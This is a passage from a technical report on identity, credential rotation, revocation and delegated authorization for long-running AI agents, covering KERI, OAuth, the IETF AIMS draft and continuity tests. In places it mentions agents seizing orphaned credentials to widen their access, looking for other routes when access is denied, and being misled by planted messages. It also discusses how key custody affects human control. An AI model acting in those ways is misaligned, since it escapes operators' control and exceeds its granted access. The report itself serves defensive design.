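| Expiry | Compares the expiry time with its own clock | When its lifetime runs out | No effect, because there is no checker |
| Revocation list | Regularly downloads a signed list of cancelled certificates | After the next download, often hours or days | It uses its last copy until that goes out of date |
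| Online status check | Asks the issuer's status server about one certificate | Minutes to days, depending on how long it may reuse an answer | It must accept the certificate unchecked or refuse it |
| Token introspection | Asks the OAuth server whether a token is still active | At the next request, if it doesn't reuse answers | It must refuse, unless it can check the token's signature and expiry itself |

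Expiry is the only method of cancelling a key that works when nobody has noticed a theft. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind, and it can last a long time. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, cites an IBM report in which breaches that began with stolen credentials took up to 186 days to identify. Short lifetimes also keep revocation lists short, because the issuer can drop an entry once the certificate has expired.

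The effectiveness of the other three methods depends on what the service does when it can't check a certificate. If it accepts the certificate anyway, a thief can keep using a cancelled one by blocking the connection to the status server. If it refuses, an outage of the status server stops every agent. One reasonable compromise is to decide by the type of request. While certificates can't be checked, the example agent could still read a server's status but not delete anything.

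*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for authorizing each tool call as it happens instead of relying on a broad credential issued at start-up. Introspection comes closest to this, but it makes every request depend on the OAuth server. A service can reduce the load on that server by reusing each answer for, say, 30 seconds, but a cancelled token can then keep working for up to 30 seconds.

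The operator has to remove the example agent's registration entry before revoking its certificate. Otherwise, the node helper may fetch another certificate.

### Credentials that outlive their source

An agent often uses one credential to get another, and the second can last longer than the first. Suppose the operator deletes the example agent's registration entry at 12:00, but the harness keeps using the last certificate:

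- The issuer signed that certificate at 11:59, so it is valid until 12:59.
- At 12:58 the harness presents it to an OAuth server and gets a one-hour access token, valid until 13:58.
- At 13:57 the harness uses the token to open a database session with an eight-hour limit, which lasts until 21:57.

The agent therefore keeps access for almost ten hours after the operator removes it. If the agent can exchange each credential until the moment it expires, the worst case is the sum of all the lifetimes, here one hour, one hour and eight hours. The total becomes unlimited if any credential in the chain never expires, such as a permanent API key that the agent creates with the access token. Open connections cause a milder form of the problem, because services commonly check a certificate only when a connection opens and may keep the connection open after the certificate expires.

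One remedy is to make each new credential expire no later than the one used to obtain it. The OAuth server would then issue a one-minute token at 12:58, and all the credentials would expire by 12:59. This is harder with an outside cloud provider, because the token the agent exchanges there may last only five minutes, so the agent would have to repeat the exchange that often. An issuer can instead record which credential each new one came from and cancel them together, but this rarely works across several companies' systems. An operator removing the example agent therefore also has to remove its permissions at the second cloud provider and the database, and close any open sessions.

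### Failures in long-running agents

Most of these problems affect any program, but agents hold more credentials than most other programs and use them over longer tasks. tianpan.co's *Agent Credential Rotation*, a blog post from April 2026, gives approximate token lifetimes of one hour for Google, eight hours for GitHub and 12 hours for Slack. An agent that used all three for 90 days would need 2,160 Google tokens, 270 GitHub tokens and 180 Slack tokens, even if it replaced each one just as it expired.

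Many software libraries read a credential once, at start-up, and keep it in memory. If a separate system then replaces the credential, the agent keeps using the old one. Ordinary monitoring shows no problem because the process is still running, even though the agent's tickets and alerts have stopped arriving. The blog post describes teams that learned of this only when users complained, but it has no figures on how often that happens. The harness can avoid stale copies by looking up the current credential for each request. The operator can also monitor the time since each credential last worked, as well as whether the process is running.

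A token can also expire halfway through a job. Suppose the example agent starts moving a database at 14:00 with a token that expires at 14:30. It stops the database, copies the data for 40 minutes, and then can't restart the database. Before starting a job, the harness should compare the time left on the token with the job's likely length, and renew the token if necessary. If a service refuses an expired token, it normally hasn't carried out the request, so the harness can get a new token and try again. But if a request times out, the service may have completed it, and repeating it could cause the kind of duplicate payment that Zheng and colleagues found.

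An ordinary program that gets an access error usually stops or retries, but a language model may look for another way to finish the task. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, warns that even tightly restricted agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. So the harness should renew expired tokens without involving the model. If someone has withdrawn the permission, the harness should tell the model so plainly and end that part of the task.

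A common recommendation is to create a short-lived credential for each task and discard it afterwards. The agent still needs a lasting way to prove its identity when it requests each credential, so the tianpan.co post goes too far in saying that this eliminates the rotation problem entirely. The issuer also has to be available at the start of every task.

### Old keys that still work

Forgotten API keys are common. GitGuardian retested valid secrets it had first found in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026, although their owners had had more than three years to replace them. It also reports that 60.4% of identities held long-lived secrets. The company profits from concern about such keys, and the first figure covers only secrets its own tools found.

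The example agent's key for the monitoring company could easily become one of them, because nothing replaces it automatically. If the company allows two keys at once, the operator can create a second, give it to the harness, wait until the company's records show no more use of the first, and then delete the first. If it allows only one, the agent will briefly lose access during the change. Someone has to carry out these steps by hand, and Barker and Barker caution that frequent manual changes can expose a key more than they protect it. Replacing the key before the run, after the move on day 40 and at retirement is probably more useful than replacing it every week.

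### Replacing the algorithm

All these procedures replace a key with another of the same kind, which doesn't help if the weakness is in the mathematics. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, eight large companies backed a US government call for everyone to speed up the same change in the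 *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026).

Without the names of the affected algorithms, an operator can't tell which of the example agent's keys are at risk. The prudent course is to plan to replace all the older public-key algorithms. If the agent starts on 1 January 2027, it will finish on 31 March, so its issuer may well change algorithms during the run. The change resembles the replacement of a root key:

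1. Update every service so that it can check the new kind of signature as well as the old.
2. Publish root and signing keys of the new kind beside the existing ones.
3. Issue certificates of the new kind to all programs.
4. Make every service reject the old kind.

Only the last step, when services stop accepting the old algorithm, gives full protection. Until then, an attacker who can break that algorithm could work out the issuer's old private key from its public key and forge a certificate for any program. Services would accept the forgery even if every honest program had switched. For the same reason, a service should take its list of permitted algorithms from its own configuration rather than use the algorithm specified in a token.

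Short-lived certificates make the third step quick, since every agent with a one-hour certificate will have a new one within the hour. The first and last steps depend on the slowest service, which for the example agent may belong to another company. The new signatures also make requests larger, because every request includes a signed token. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the new standards, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type.

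An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once quantum attacks become practical. By then the agent's one-hour certificates and access tokens will have expired, but the monitoring company's API key may still work. The operator should replace that key after the connections that carry it have moved to post-quantum encryption, because a new key sent over the old connections could also be recorded.

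Operators may also have to change algorithms more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but HAWK was meant for use after this migration. According to Domain Brief, ICANN plans to create a DNS root key for ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, in 2027 and to retire the current key type in 2029. ECDSA is not one of the post-quantum standards, so the root will need at least one more change after that.

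## What makes it the same agent after its keys, model and machine have changed?

By day 60, the example agent has used nearly 2,900 keys, restarted about 60 times and moved to another cluster. Suppose the company behind its model then retires that version, and the operator switches to a newer one. Almost nothing from day 1 is still running. Services must nevertheless decide whether to accept the program under its old name, and an investigator may need to know whether it was responsible for a deletion on day 15. "The same agent" has only this practical meaning here, and implies nothing about whether the agent is conscious or a person.

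A program may count as the same agent for any of three main reasons: an issuer's registry lists it as that agent, an unbroken chain of keys connects it to the original, or someone with authority approved each change to its stored state. It could also be judged by whether it still behaves the same way, but a copy can easily pass that test.

### A record in the registry

Ordinary workload identity already relies on a registry. In SPIRE, the example agent is whatever program matches the registration entry for its name. SoulAuth, the identity system by Wang and colleagues, extends the idea to agents that outlast their software. It keeps one permanent record for each "actor", human or AI, and stores everything replaceable separately:

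| Record | What it describes | For the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who is acting | The maintenance agent |
| Account | A person's email address, username and similar details | None |
| Client | The software taking part in the login | The harness |
| Credential | How the actor proves its identity | The current key |
| Session | How long an earlier login still counts | An open database login |

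Treating any two of these as the same thing causes problems. If the client defined the identity, changing the harness would create a new agent, and two agents using the same harness would count as one. If every actor needed an account, an agent would have to pose as a person. A program that handles a single request and then stops needs no actor record, because its actions can be attributed to the application that started it.

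Wang and colleagues say that a new key, client or host must not silently turn the agent into a different actor, and that the record of its past acts must not be rewritten. They also distinguish whether an agent is the same actor from whether it is still trusted. If the operator cancels the example agent's key on day 30, the agent remains the same actor, but the operator must decide whether to also end the sessions it opened with that key.

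If cluster B has its own registry, the agent has a record in each cluster. SoulAuth links two such records only through an explicit binding, because similar names or email addresses don't prove that the records refer to the same actor.

The registry answer is only as reliable as the people and programs that can edit the registry. An attacker who attaches a new key to the example agent's record can pass as the agent without stealing its real key. SoulAuth's security analysis assumes nobody has taken over the registry's stored records or root keys. That is a large assumption for a maintenance agent that may have administrator rights over the issuer.

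SoulAuth's software doesn't yet fully meet its design. Version 0.1.0 passed 188 unit tests, 355 integration assertions and 61 checks of whether the code follows the architecture, but nine further architecture checks remain unmet, so Wang and colleagues report only "partial conformance". AI actors can already log in without a human account and change keys without becoming new actors. Backward continuity is weaker because the audit trail, which an operator would need when investigating an old incident, contains human-style account numbers.

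### An unbroken chain of keys

A registry makes the agent's identity depend on whoever runs the registry. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are an attempt to avoid that. A DID is a name that leads to a short document listing its current public keys, so the owner can replace a key by updating the document and keep the name. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) explain in *Who Governs the Machine?* that people propose DIDs for AI agents because an agent could then prove its identity and origin without depending on a single provider. The World Wide Web Consortium maintains the standard. The latest version, Sporny and Longley's *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (2026), was a Candidate Recommendation in March, the stage at which developers test a specification before it becomes final.

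Under the DID standard, each type of DID, called a method, has its own rule for who may update the document. With the `did:web` method, the document sits on an ordinary website, which is still a registry, though a very small one. Anyone who controls the website can therefore replace the keys.

*Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (Smith, 2019) describes a scheme in which the owner derives an identifier from the first key and keeps a signed log of every later key change. Anyone with a copy of the log can check it, wherever the copy came from. The scheme is still under development, and Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) reached version 1.1 in January. The Decentralized Identity Foundation has also defined a DID method that turns a KERI log into a DID document.

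KERI has to prevent a thief who steals the current key from using it to appoint a new one. Its solution is pre-rotation, in which the owner chooses each key one step ahead and publishes only its hash. Call the successive key pairs K0, K1, K2 and so on:

| Log entry | Public key it reveals | Commitment it makes | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: creation | K0 | Hash of K1 | K0 |
| 1: first rotation | K1 | Hash of K2 | K1 |
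| 2: second rotation | K2 | Hash of K3 | K2 |

When a service receives entry 1, it checks that the entry contains the hash of entry 0, that the revealed key K1 matches the hash promised in entry 0, and that K1 signed the new entry. It then stores the hash of K2 for next time.

A thief who copies K0's private key can sign ordinary messages as the agent until the owner rotates. To take over the identity, the thief would have to write an entry 1 that names their own key, but that key's hash wouldn't match the one in entry 0. The thief can't calculate K1's private key either, because even its public key is still secret. This also gives some protection against quantum computers, which would first have to reverse the hash.

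After entry 1, K1 becomes the everyday signing key and can never authorise another rotation. Only K2 can authorise the next one, so the owner can keep K2 somewhere safer while K1 is exposed to daily use.

The protection also depends on services having seen the genuine log. If an attacker obtains K1 months later, they can write a different entry 1 that promises a key of their own, and it will look valid on its own. A service that has the original entry will notice the conflict, but a service new to the log might not. In KERI, an identifier's owner can therefore appoint witnesses, which are servers that sign the first version of each entry they receive and refuse any conflicting one. The creation entry has a similar weakness if the identifier depends on K0 alone. Smith suggests publishing entries 0 and 1 together and destroying K0 immediately.

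### Control of the next key

A thief who gets K2 before the owner uses it can publish entry 2 first and promise a K3 of their own. Services will accept that entry, and the owner's later one will look like the forgery. Smith acknowledges that the scheme cannot recover the controlling keys once an attacker has fully captured them. With a registry, an administrator could correct the record.

In KERI, whoever holds the next key controls the identity, whether that is a person or a program. If the operator gave the example agent's next key to a newly written program with none of its memories, the log would remain unbroken and the new program would count as the same agent. If the agent's harness holds both keys, the agent can renew its identity indefinitely without asking an issuer, but a thief who copies its disk gets both keys and can take over the identity. If the operator holds the next key,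 the agent can't rotate its keys alone, so the choice of who holds that key affects how much control humans keep over the agent.

KERI also allows delegation, a compromise in which the operator has one identifier and the agent has another that depends on it. Each of the agent's rotations then needs a matching entry in the operator's log, so a thief who steals only the agent's keys can't take over its identity. But a service must check every rotation since the beginning, and changing the key every 30 minutes would soon make the log very long. Rotating at each daily restart is more practical because it would produce only about 90 entries in the whole run.

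### An authorised lineage of state

The third answer, lineage, follows the agent's memory and instructions, which a chain of keys doesn't record. By this answer, the continuing agent is the one whose present state developed from the earlier state through changes that the right people approved. Zhao and Zhao's runtime-independent agents and the Continuity Kernel, a system for installing approved states, both use this approach.

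*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how to check one such change. The test examines the records that accompany a proposed new state, and doesn't ask the agent any questions. The state includes the agent's history, memories, knowledge, beliefs, relationships, rules and description of itself, but not the language model.

The records contain a hash of the old state, a list of changes, the signatures of whoever proposed them, and the supporting evidence. The verifier applies the changes to the old state and confirms that the result matches the new one. It then makes eight checks. Three test whether the change starts from the right predecessor, whether the signers had authority for it, and whether the evidence is genuine. The other five apply the policy's rules on history, timing, beliefs, relationships and protected norms.

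The verdict is valid, invalid or indeterminate. Suppose the example agent's new state includes the belief that a user approved deleting old backups. If the conversation log shows that the user refused, the change is invalid. If the log is unavailable, the verdict is indeterminate and the operator can try again later.

He and Yu also prove that no test can tell whether a continuation is authorised from the new state alone. Two requests to continue the agent could contain exactly the same state, one signed by an authorised operator and the other by someone the policy excludes. A test that uses only the state must accept both with the same probability, *p*. If it must never accept the unauthorised request, then *p* = 0, and it never accepts the authorised one either. The test therefore needs evidence beyond the state that differs between the two requests.

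Genuine ancestry isn't enough either, because the agent's policy may forbid some changes. Someone with permission to edit the agent's rules might delete one that the policy marks as permanent. That change would be invalid even though all the signatures and hashes would be correct.

The main experiment used 576 artificial records: 240 valid, 240 invalid and 96 with missing evidence.

| Method | Valid changes accepted | Invalid changes accepted |
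|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the old and new states | 78.8% | 60% |
| Overlap of memories | 100% | 100% |
| Ancestry checks only | 100% | 80% |
| Full test | 100% | 0% |

The full test's perfect score shows only that the software follows its specification, because the program that generated the records also labelled them using the policy that the verifier applies. The simpler methods' failures are more informative, since they show what a system misses if it compares only memories or ancestry. No real agent took part, and the "model replacements" only changed a model's name in a record.

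The time needed for checks is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. A typical check took about 6 milliseconds, and the largest combined set of changes and evidence took 173 milliseconds, not counting the time to fetch evidence or store the result. Writing a good policy is harder. If the policy allows its own rules to be weakened a little at a time, the agent can lose all its original restrictions through a series of valid changes. Genuine records can also contain false information, such as a lie that the agent read on a web page.

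### Similar behaviour

One way to try to test whether an agent is still the same is to check what it remembers and how it acts, as people often do to recognise each other. Zhao and Zhao (2026) introduce a benchmark for this, PAI-Bench, in *Identity Is More Than Recall*. They give an agent a written identity, including its name, mission, values and the earlier agent it descends from, then test whether it can recall these facts, act on them and resist attempts to change them. The main study used 16 invented identities, 32 tests and three OpenAI models, producing 1,536 answers.

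The agents named their parent in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one of 48 when asked for a short description of who they were and where they came from. The omission doesn't mean they had forgotten, and "where you come from" isn't an obvious request for a parent's name. In a follow-up with eight identities, the number of descriptions that included the agent's name, its parent and what it called its collaborator rose from none to seven when the prompt explicitly asked for all three. The wording of a question can therefore make an agent seem to have lost part of its identity.

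The result also depends on which AI model grades the answers. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model gave the same grade to only 48.3% of the answers they both graded, and the overall scores given by the Anthropic model averaged 12.5 percentage points lower.

A copy can pass because the harness loads the agent's identity from a file at the start of each conversation. In an early version of the benchmark, agents scored 11.3% without the identity text and 94% with it repeated in the prompt. Anyone who copies the file can expect similar answers from the same model. Zhao and Zhao relied on this in the follow-up, putting each question to a fresh replica of the agent. Testing replicas this way is useful for measuring behaviour, but it can't show which replica has the right to act.

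He and Yu argue formally that an unauthorised program with the agent's state and way of responding will pass any behavioural test that doesn't check who authorised the agent to continue. They planned a behavioural test for their experiment but didn't run it.

### Four hard cases

The answers differ most when something has gone wrong or an operator has changed an important part of the agent:

| Case | Registry | Key chain | State lineage | Behaviour |
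|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | Same agent | Same agent | Same if the change was authorised | May differ |
| Restored backup | Same agent | Same if it gets the current keys | Same once it recovers the missing events | Usually passes |
| Two copies with equal memories | Both match | Both match until they rotate | Both match if both have the full records | Both pass |
| Lost key | Same agent, new key | May lose its identity | Same if an authorised person approves | No help |

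**A replaced model.** Of the four, only behaviour is likely to reveal a problem here. In PAI-Bench, the three models scored 56%, 57% and 80% on acting according to the same set of invented identities. The sample was small and an AI judge gave the marks, but a gap that large would matter to an operator. After the switch on day 60, the example agent might have the same name, keys and memories but restart servers much more readily. The operator should compare its decisions on the same test cases before and after the change. Zhao and Zhao recommend such a comparison for agents that move between systems, but haven't yet run one.

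**A restored backup.** Suppose the operator restores the agent on day 70 from a copy made on day 60. The registry still lists it as the same actor, but must not accept any credentials cancelled in between. Restoring an old copy of the registry would be worse, since it could make those credentials valid again. If the agent used KERI and rotated daily, both keys in the backup would be out of date, and it would have to get the current ones from somewhere else. He and Yu require the agent to recover the recorded events of the missing ten days before it regains its authority. A behavioural test would probably not detect the gap unless it included questions about those days.

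When two copies of an agent have the same memories, none of the four answers can reliably pick the rightful one. Both copies match the same registry record and respond the same way. If both hold the next KERI key, they will produce conflicting log entries when they rotate, and the witnesses will sign whichever arrives first. The conflict exposes the duplication, but the first to rotate may be the copy that should have stopped. He and Yu concede that if a live copy has the complete authorised records, a verifier working only from those records can't tell it from the original. Services therefore need the outside record that Zhao and Zhao call for, and a way to check which copy is calling.

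**A lost key.** Replacing a lost key is routine for a registry. The issuer gives the agent a new key under the old name, as it did after the power cut on day 12. With KERI, losing the everyday key is harmless if the next key survives. If the next key is lost, the owner can never rotate again, even though the agent's memory and software are intact. The owner can reduce this risk by creating several keys and requiring, say, any two of three. A draft from the W3C Credentials Community Group proposes three ways to recover a DID after losing its keys. It uses secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it. But people or services that together hold enough pieces could also take over the identity. An operator should never issue a new key just because an agent correctly answers questions about its past, since anyone with its memory files could do the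 same.

A registry is probably the best basis for issuing credentials to an agent that works mainly within one company, because mistakes are easy to correct and lost keys are easy to replace. The operator can add lineage checks before restoring permissions to an agent whose state has changed. A key chain is more useful when the agent deals with several organisations that don't trust a common issuer, provided someone can keep the next key safe.

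## What do current proposals for authenticating agents require?

Most current proposals take the registry approach, in which an issuer keeps a record of each agent and gives it credentials. The central proposal is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The IETF's WIMSE group has developed it since September 2026 as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, but it will be some time before it becomes a finished standard.

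The authors work for Defakto Security, Amazon, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity or security products. They propose no new protocol. One of them argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the necessary standards already exist, and that people kept reinventing them for agents because nobody had combined them.

IETF minutes (2026) record doubts within the group. In June, Yaron Sheffer supported adoption but compared the draft to a "shopping list of standards" and said it had too little on how WIMSE and OAuth interact. In July, one participant opposed adoption because the draft conflated its definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. The second objection matters most for agents on laptops. NIST points out that people often run these agents under their own user accounts, with all of their own access. An issuer that checks only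 the account can't tell the agent from its owner.

### The layers of the IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues call their model an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. Each layer depends on the ones before it, except that policy and compliance apply to all of them:

| Layer | Main requirement | What the operator must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Exactly one per agent, stable for as long as the identity lasts | When one identity ends and another begins |
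| Credentials | Tied to the identifier by a key, with an expiry time | Format and lifetime |
| Provisioning | Automatic renewal, with checks on the agent and its host | Which evidence to check |
| Authentication | Proof of identity on the connection, in each request, or both | Which method suits each service |
| Authorization | OAuth access tokens | How to turn a task into a list of permissions |
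| Monitoring and remediation | Durable logs, and a response to warnings | Which warnings to subscribe to |
| Policy | Versioned rules that people can review | What the rules are |
| Compliance | Audits of behaviour against the policy | What counts as compliant |

Each time the issuer renews a credential, it should recheck the evidence about the agent, its software and its host. It can then refuse to renew it, shorten the credential's lifetime, change its attributes, or attach a different identifier. If the example agent's node had missed a security update, the issuer might give the agent ten-minute certificates until someone installed the update.

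SPIRE does only part of this, because its node helper examines the harness's process only when the harness connects. A renewal therefore confirms that the operator hasn't deleted the agent's registration entry, but gives little information about what has happened to the process since it connected.

Kasselman and colleagues also claim that short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime from expiry. That is true only while the issuer is working, and the issuer was not working during the power cut on day 12.

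The draft's ban on giving the language model any credentials is easy to follow if the harness makes every request. Its advice against fixed API keys is harder to follow. The draft lets an agent exchange its main credential for one that an older system accepts, but it offers no solution for services that don't support this exchange, such as the monitoring company's.

### How OAuth carries a user's permission

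Suppose a user wants the example agent to restore database backups on their behalf. Under the draft, the harness gets permission in four steps:

1. The harness sends the user's browser to an authorization server, the OAuth service that issues tokens.
2. The user logs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the access.
3. The server sends the harness a short code.
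4. The harness returns the code, proves the agent's own identity with its current credential, and receives an access token.

The server checks the user and the agent separately. A token might contain these fields, which OAuth calls claims:

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | `spiffe://acme-ops/agents/maintenance` | The agent using the permission |
| `sub` | `dana@acme.example` | The user who gave it |
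| `aud` | `https://db.acme.example` | The service that should accept it |
| `scope` | `backup.read backup.restore` | What the agent may do |
| `exp` | 15:00 | When the token expires |

A service has to check both `sub` and `client_id`. If it checked only `sub`, it would treat the agent as Dana and allow anything Dana may do. If it checked only `client_id`, the agent could use Dana's permission while working for someone else. An agent can also get a token for its own work, with no user involved, and in some of these tokens `sub` names the agent. A service that treats every `sub` as a person would then record the agent as a person.

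The database's restore tool may need to call a separate storage service. Kasselman and colleagues say the tool should not forward the agent's token, because every service that handles a token is another place where it could be stolen. Instead, the tool can use OAuth token exchange, sending the token to the authorization server and receiving a new one addressed to the storage service. The exchange standard distinguishes the subject, whose permission is in use, from the actor using it. The new token can therefore show that the tool was acting for the agent, which was acting for Dana.

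If the storage service belongs to another company with its own authorization server, the first company's server issues a signed grant, and the storage company's server accepts it and issues the access token. This works when the companies have agreed to trust each other's servers. But *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and few handovers, and do not adequately limit or verify permission that agents pass on repeatedly.

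### Limiting a token to one transaction

An ordinary access token usually works for many requests. Suppose Dana's token passes through five small programs inside the database service, and one of them crashes and writes the token to an error file. Anyone who finds the file before 15:00 could use it to restore a different backup over the current data.

Transaction tokens greatly limit what someone can do with a token they find in the error file. As soon as an access token arrives, the database service exchanges it for a token that covers one transaction, such as restoring the `orders` table from Tuesday's backup. The new token contains a unique transaction number and details of the original request. The internal programs pass this token along and should reject it if it is used for a different table or as a general access token.

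The specification for transaction tokens is still a draft, and the tokens work mainly inside one trust domain. At the July meeting, Brian Campbell described OAuth as the system for requests from outside the domain and WIMSE as the one for requests within it. Another participant mentioned work on carrying transaction tokens across domains. A transaction token also can't correct a bad request, so if a planted message persuades the agent to restore the wrong backup, the token will describe that backup.

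### Approval outside the agent's interface

For a risky operation, the authorization server may require Dana to confirm. Many harnesses already show a box asking the user to allow a tool call. Under the draft, a click in that box is not sufficient authorization, because the harness both shows the question and reports the answer, so the service has no independent evidence that the user approved.

The approval must instead go through the authorization server. In OpenID's Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), for example, the harness sends the server a request, the server sends a notification to Dana's phone, and the server issues a token only after Dana approves it there. A compromised harness could still send a misleading description of the operation, so the notification should show what the token will actually permit.

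CIBA requires the agent to start the approval process. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that this works poorly when the need for approval arises partway through a task. For example, the restore tool might detect after 20 minutes that it must overwrite newer records, but it has no agreed way to pause, ask Dana and resume.

People also stop reading requests that arrive too often. NIST compares this to attacks in which a thief sends login notifications until the victim accepts one. An agent that asked for approval 20 times a day would ask 1,800 times in 90 days, and the user would read few of the later requests carefully. NIST mentions "flight plans" as one alternative, where the user reviews and approves a set of planned actions together. This suits routine maintenance better than an emergency, when the agent can't predict what it will need.

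### When the user is away for three weeks

Now suppose Dana keeps the permission in place and goes on leave from day 30 to day 51, without a work phone. If each access token lasts one hour, the agent needs about 504 new ones during that time.

If the server issued a refresh token that lasts for months, the agent can get all 504 access tokens without anyone noticing. The work continues, but Dana, the only person who knows what the permission was for, can't see how the agent is using it. If the server requires Dana to log in again every 14 days, the agent will lose access at some point during the leave, and a CIBA notification will go unanswered.

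Access across several organisations is more difficult. *Sender-Constrained Delegation Handle for Asynchronous OAuth 2.0 Identity Chaining* (Zhu and Currie, 2026) describes an agent whose exchanged token expires while the user is unavailable for a second login step. Zhu and Currie argue that the agent has no standard way to renew the token without side effects such as wider privileges. In May they proposed a new kind of credential for this case.

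By July, the proposal had become simpler. IETF's *Delegated Refresh Tokens* (2026) explains that the token exchange standard already lets a server return a refresh token for use when the user is absent. But the standard does not specify whether later tokens must name the same user, keep the full chain of actors, or work only for the original program. In August, Zhu and Berg's *Delegated Refresh Tokens for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) kept this narrower aim. These details affect attribution. If a server dropped the chain of actors at the first refresh, the storage service's records for days 31 to 51 would wrongly show Dana restoring backups while on holiday.

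A speaker at the July meeting proposed offline access without refresh tokens, and several participants replied that the IETF's OAuth group should handle the problem. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, proposes a separate protocol for agents that need access to several service providers on a user's behalf. With so many competing drafts, an operator can't yet expect two companies' servers to handle an absent user the same way.

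Tying a refresh token to a private key protects the token from theft, but the example agent's key changes every 30 minutes, and after each change the agent could no longer use a token tied to the old key. The server should instead tie the token to the agent's identifier and accept whichever current key the issuer has certified for that identifier.

The operator can avoid much of this by deciding in advance whose work the agent is doing. Routine backups and restarts are usually the operator's responsibility, so the agent should have its own permission for them. It should need Dana's permission only for tasks that Dana has a particular right to approve, and those can wait until day 51. The agent's own permission must not cover those tasks, or the agent could continue them after Dana had withdrawn consent.

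### Changing access while the agent runs

An access token can keep working after the facts behind it have changed, for example if a user leaves the company before their token expires. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID specification, defines messages that systems can send each other to report such changes. The Shared Signals Framework delivers these messages.

Under the draft, any participant, including services, tools and the agent itself, may subscribe to these messages. A message might report that someone has ended a session or that an agent has become riskier. The receiver should then close sessions, discard stored tokens, reduce permissions, or check its policy again before allowing more requests. It must not keep using permissions it knows are out of date.

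Notifying services when an agent's registration is deleted could solve the problem of credentials that keep working after their source is gone. In the earlier example, the operator deleted the agent's registration entry at 12:00, but a database session stayed open until 21:57. If the deletion had triggered a message to the database, the database could have closed the session within seconds.

Messages can also reduce access without removing it. Suppose monitoring software detects on day 15 that the agent has started requesting unusual deletions. It could report a higher risk, and the database could then let the agent read but not delete until someone investigates. Short credential lifetimes alone can't do this, because the issuer would still have to wait for the current credential to expire.

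The benefit depends on who subscribes. Kasselman and colleagues make subscription optional, and they require enforcement "without undue delay" but set no specific time limit. The monitoring company knows the agent only by its API key, so it probably couldn't match a message to the agent. The services should enforce the changes themselves, because if only the agent's harness receives a message, enforcement depends on the harness giving up its own access. Messages can also fail to arrive, so the tokens still need short lifetimes.

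### Advice from OpenID and NIST, and rules in current products

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains CAEP, reached a similar view of existing standards in its October 2025 white paper on agents. It found OAuth adequate for an agent that works within one organisation while its user is present, but saw larger gaps where agents work across organisations, continue after the user has left, or pass permissions to other agents. Better standards alone won't close another gap, which a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described in a reply to NIST. This gap is between the detailed control that people expect from identity systems and what organisations have actually deployed.

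In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how companies might identify agents and how agents differ from other software. By August, NIST was advising that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it, and warning against letting agents use people's passwords. It recommended many of the same standards as Kasselman and colleagues. It was less confident about consumer services, which may be unable to tell an agent from a customer if the customer has shared a password.

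In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth (2026) on design principles for agents. The post's title uses the same term as the IETF draft. NIST's advice is voluntary for most companies, though it often influences what they buy.

The 2025 specifications of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, make authorization optional, but a tool server that uses authorization over the web follows OAuth. The server must accept only tokens meant for it and must not forward them to other services. These rules protect the tokens, but they don't necessarily identify each agent. An MCP client name may refer to a whole application, so two agents running in the same application could be indistinguishable to the server.

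MCP also lets a tool server ask the user for more information during a task. Under the protocol, servers should not request sensitive information this way. NIST explains that if a user replies with a password, the agent can impersonate that user. Separating `client_id` from `sub` then no longer distinguishes the agent from the user.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a commercial product, gives each agent its own identity in a company's directory. In the design Microsoft published in late 2025, these identities have no passwords or keys. Developers create agents from a shared blueprint, which uses its own credential to get tokens for each agent. Administrators can tell the agents apart in logs, and developers have only the blueprint's credential to rotate. But anyone who steals that credential may be able to act as every agent created from the blueprint.

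*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for companies that host many agents. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the draft as exploratory, not as the company's position. The problem it addresses is that the employee who creates an agent usually can't approve credentials for it at outside services, so all the agents end up sharing one credential. Under the proposal, an administrator tells each service once to trust the hosting platform. The platform signs a short statement for each agent, and the service must accept agents it has never seen before.

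This makes it easy to give every agent a separate name, but the service then relies on the platform to identify which agents exist. An attacker who controlled the platform's signing key could invent new ones. The signed statements are also bearer credentials for now, because Carleton has left proof of key possession for a later version.

### One lasting identity or one per task?

Some designers want an agent to keep one identity for its lifetime, while others want a new identity for each task or each running copy.

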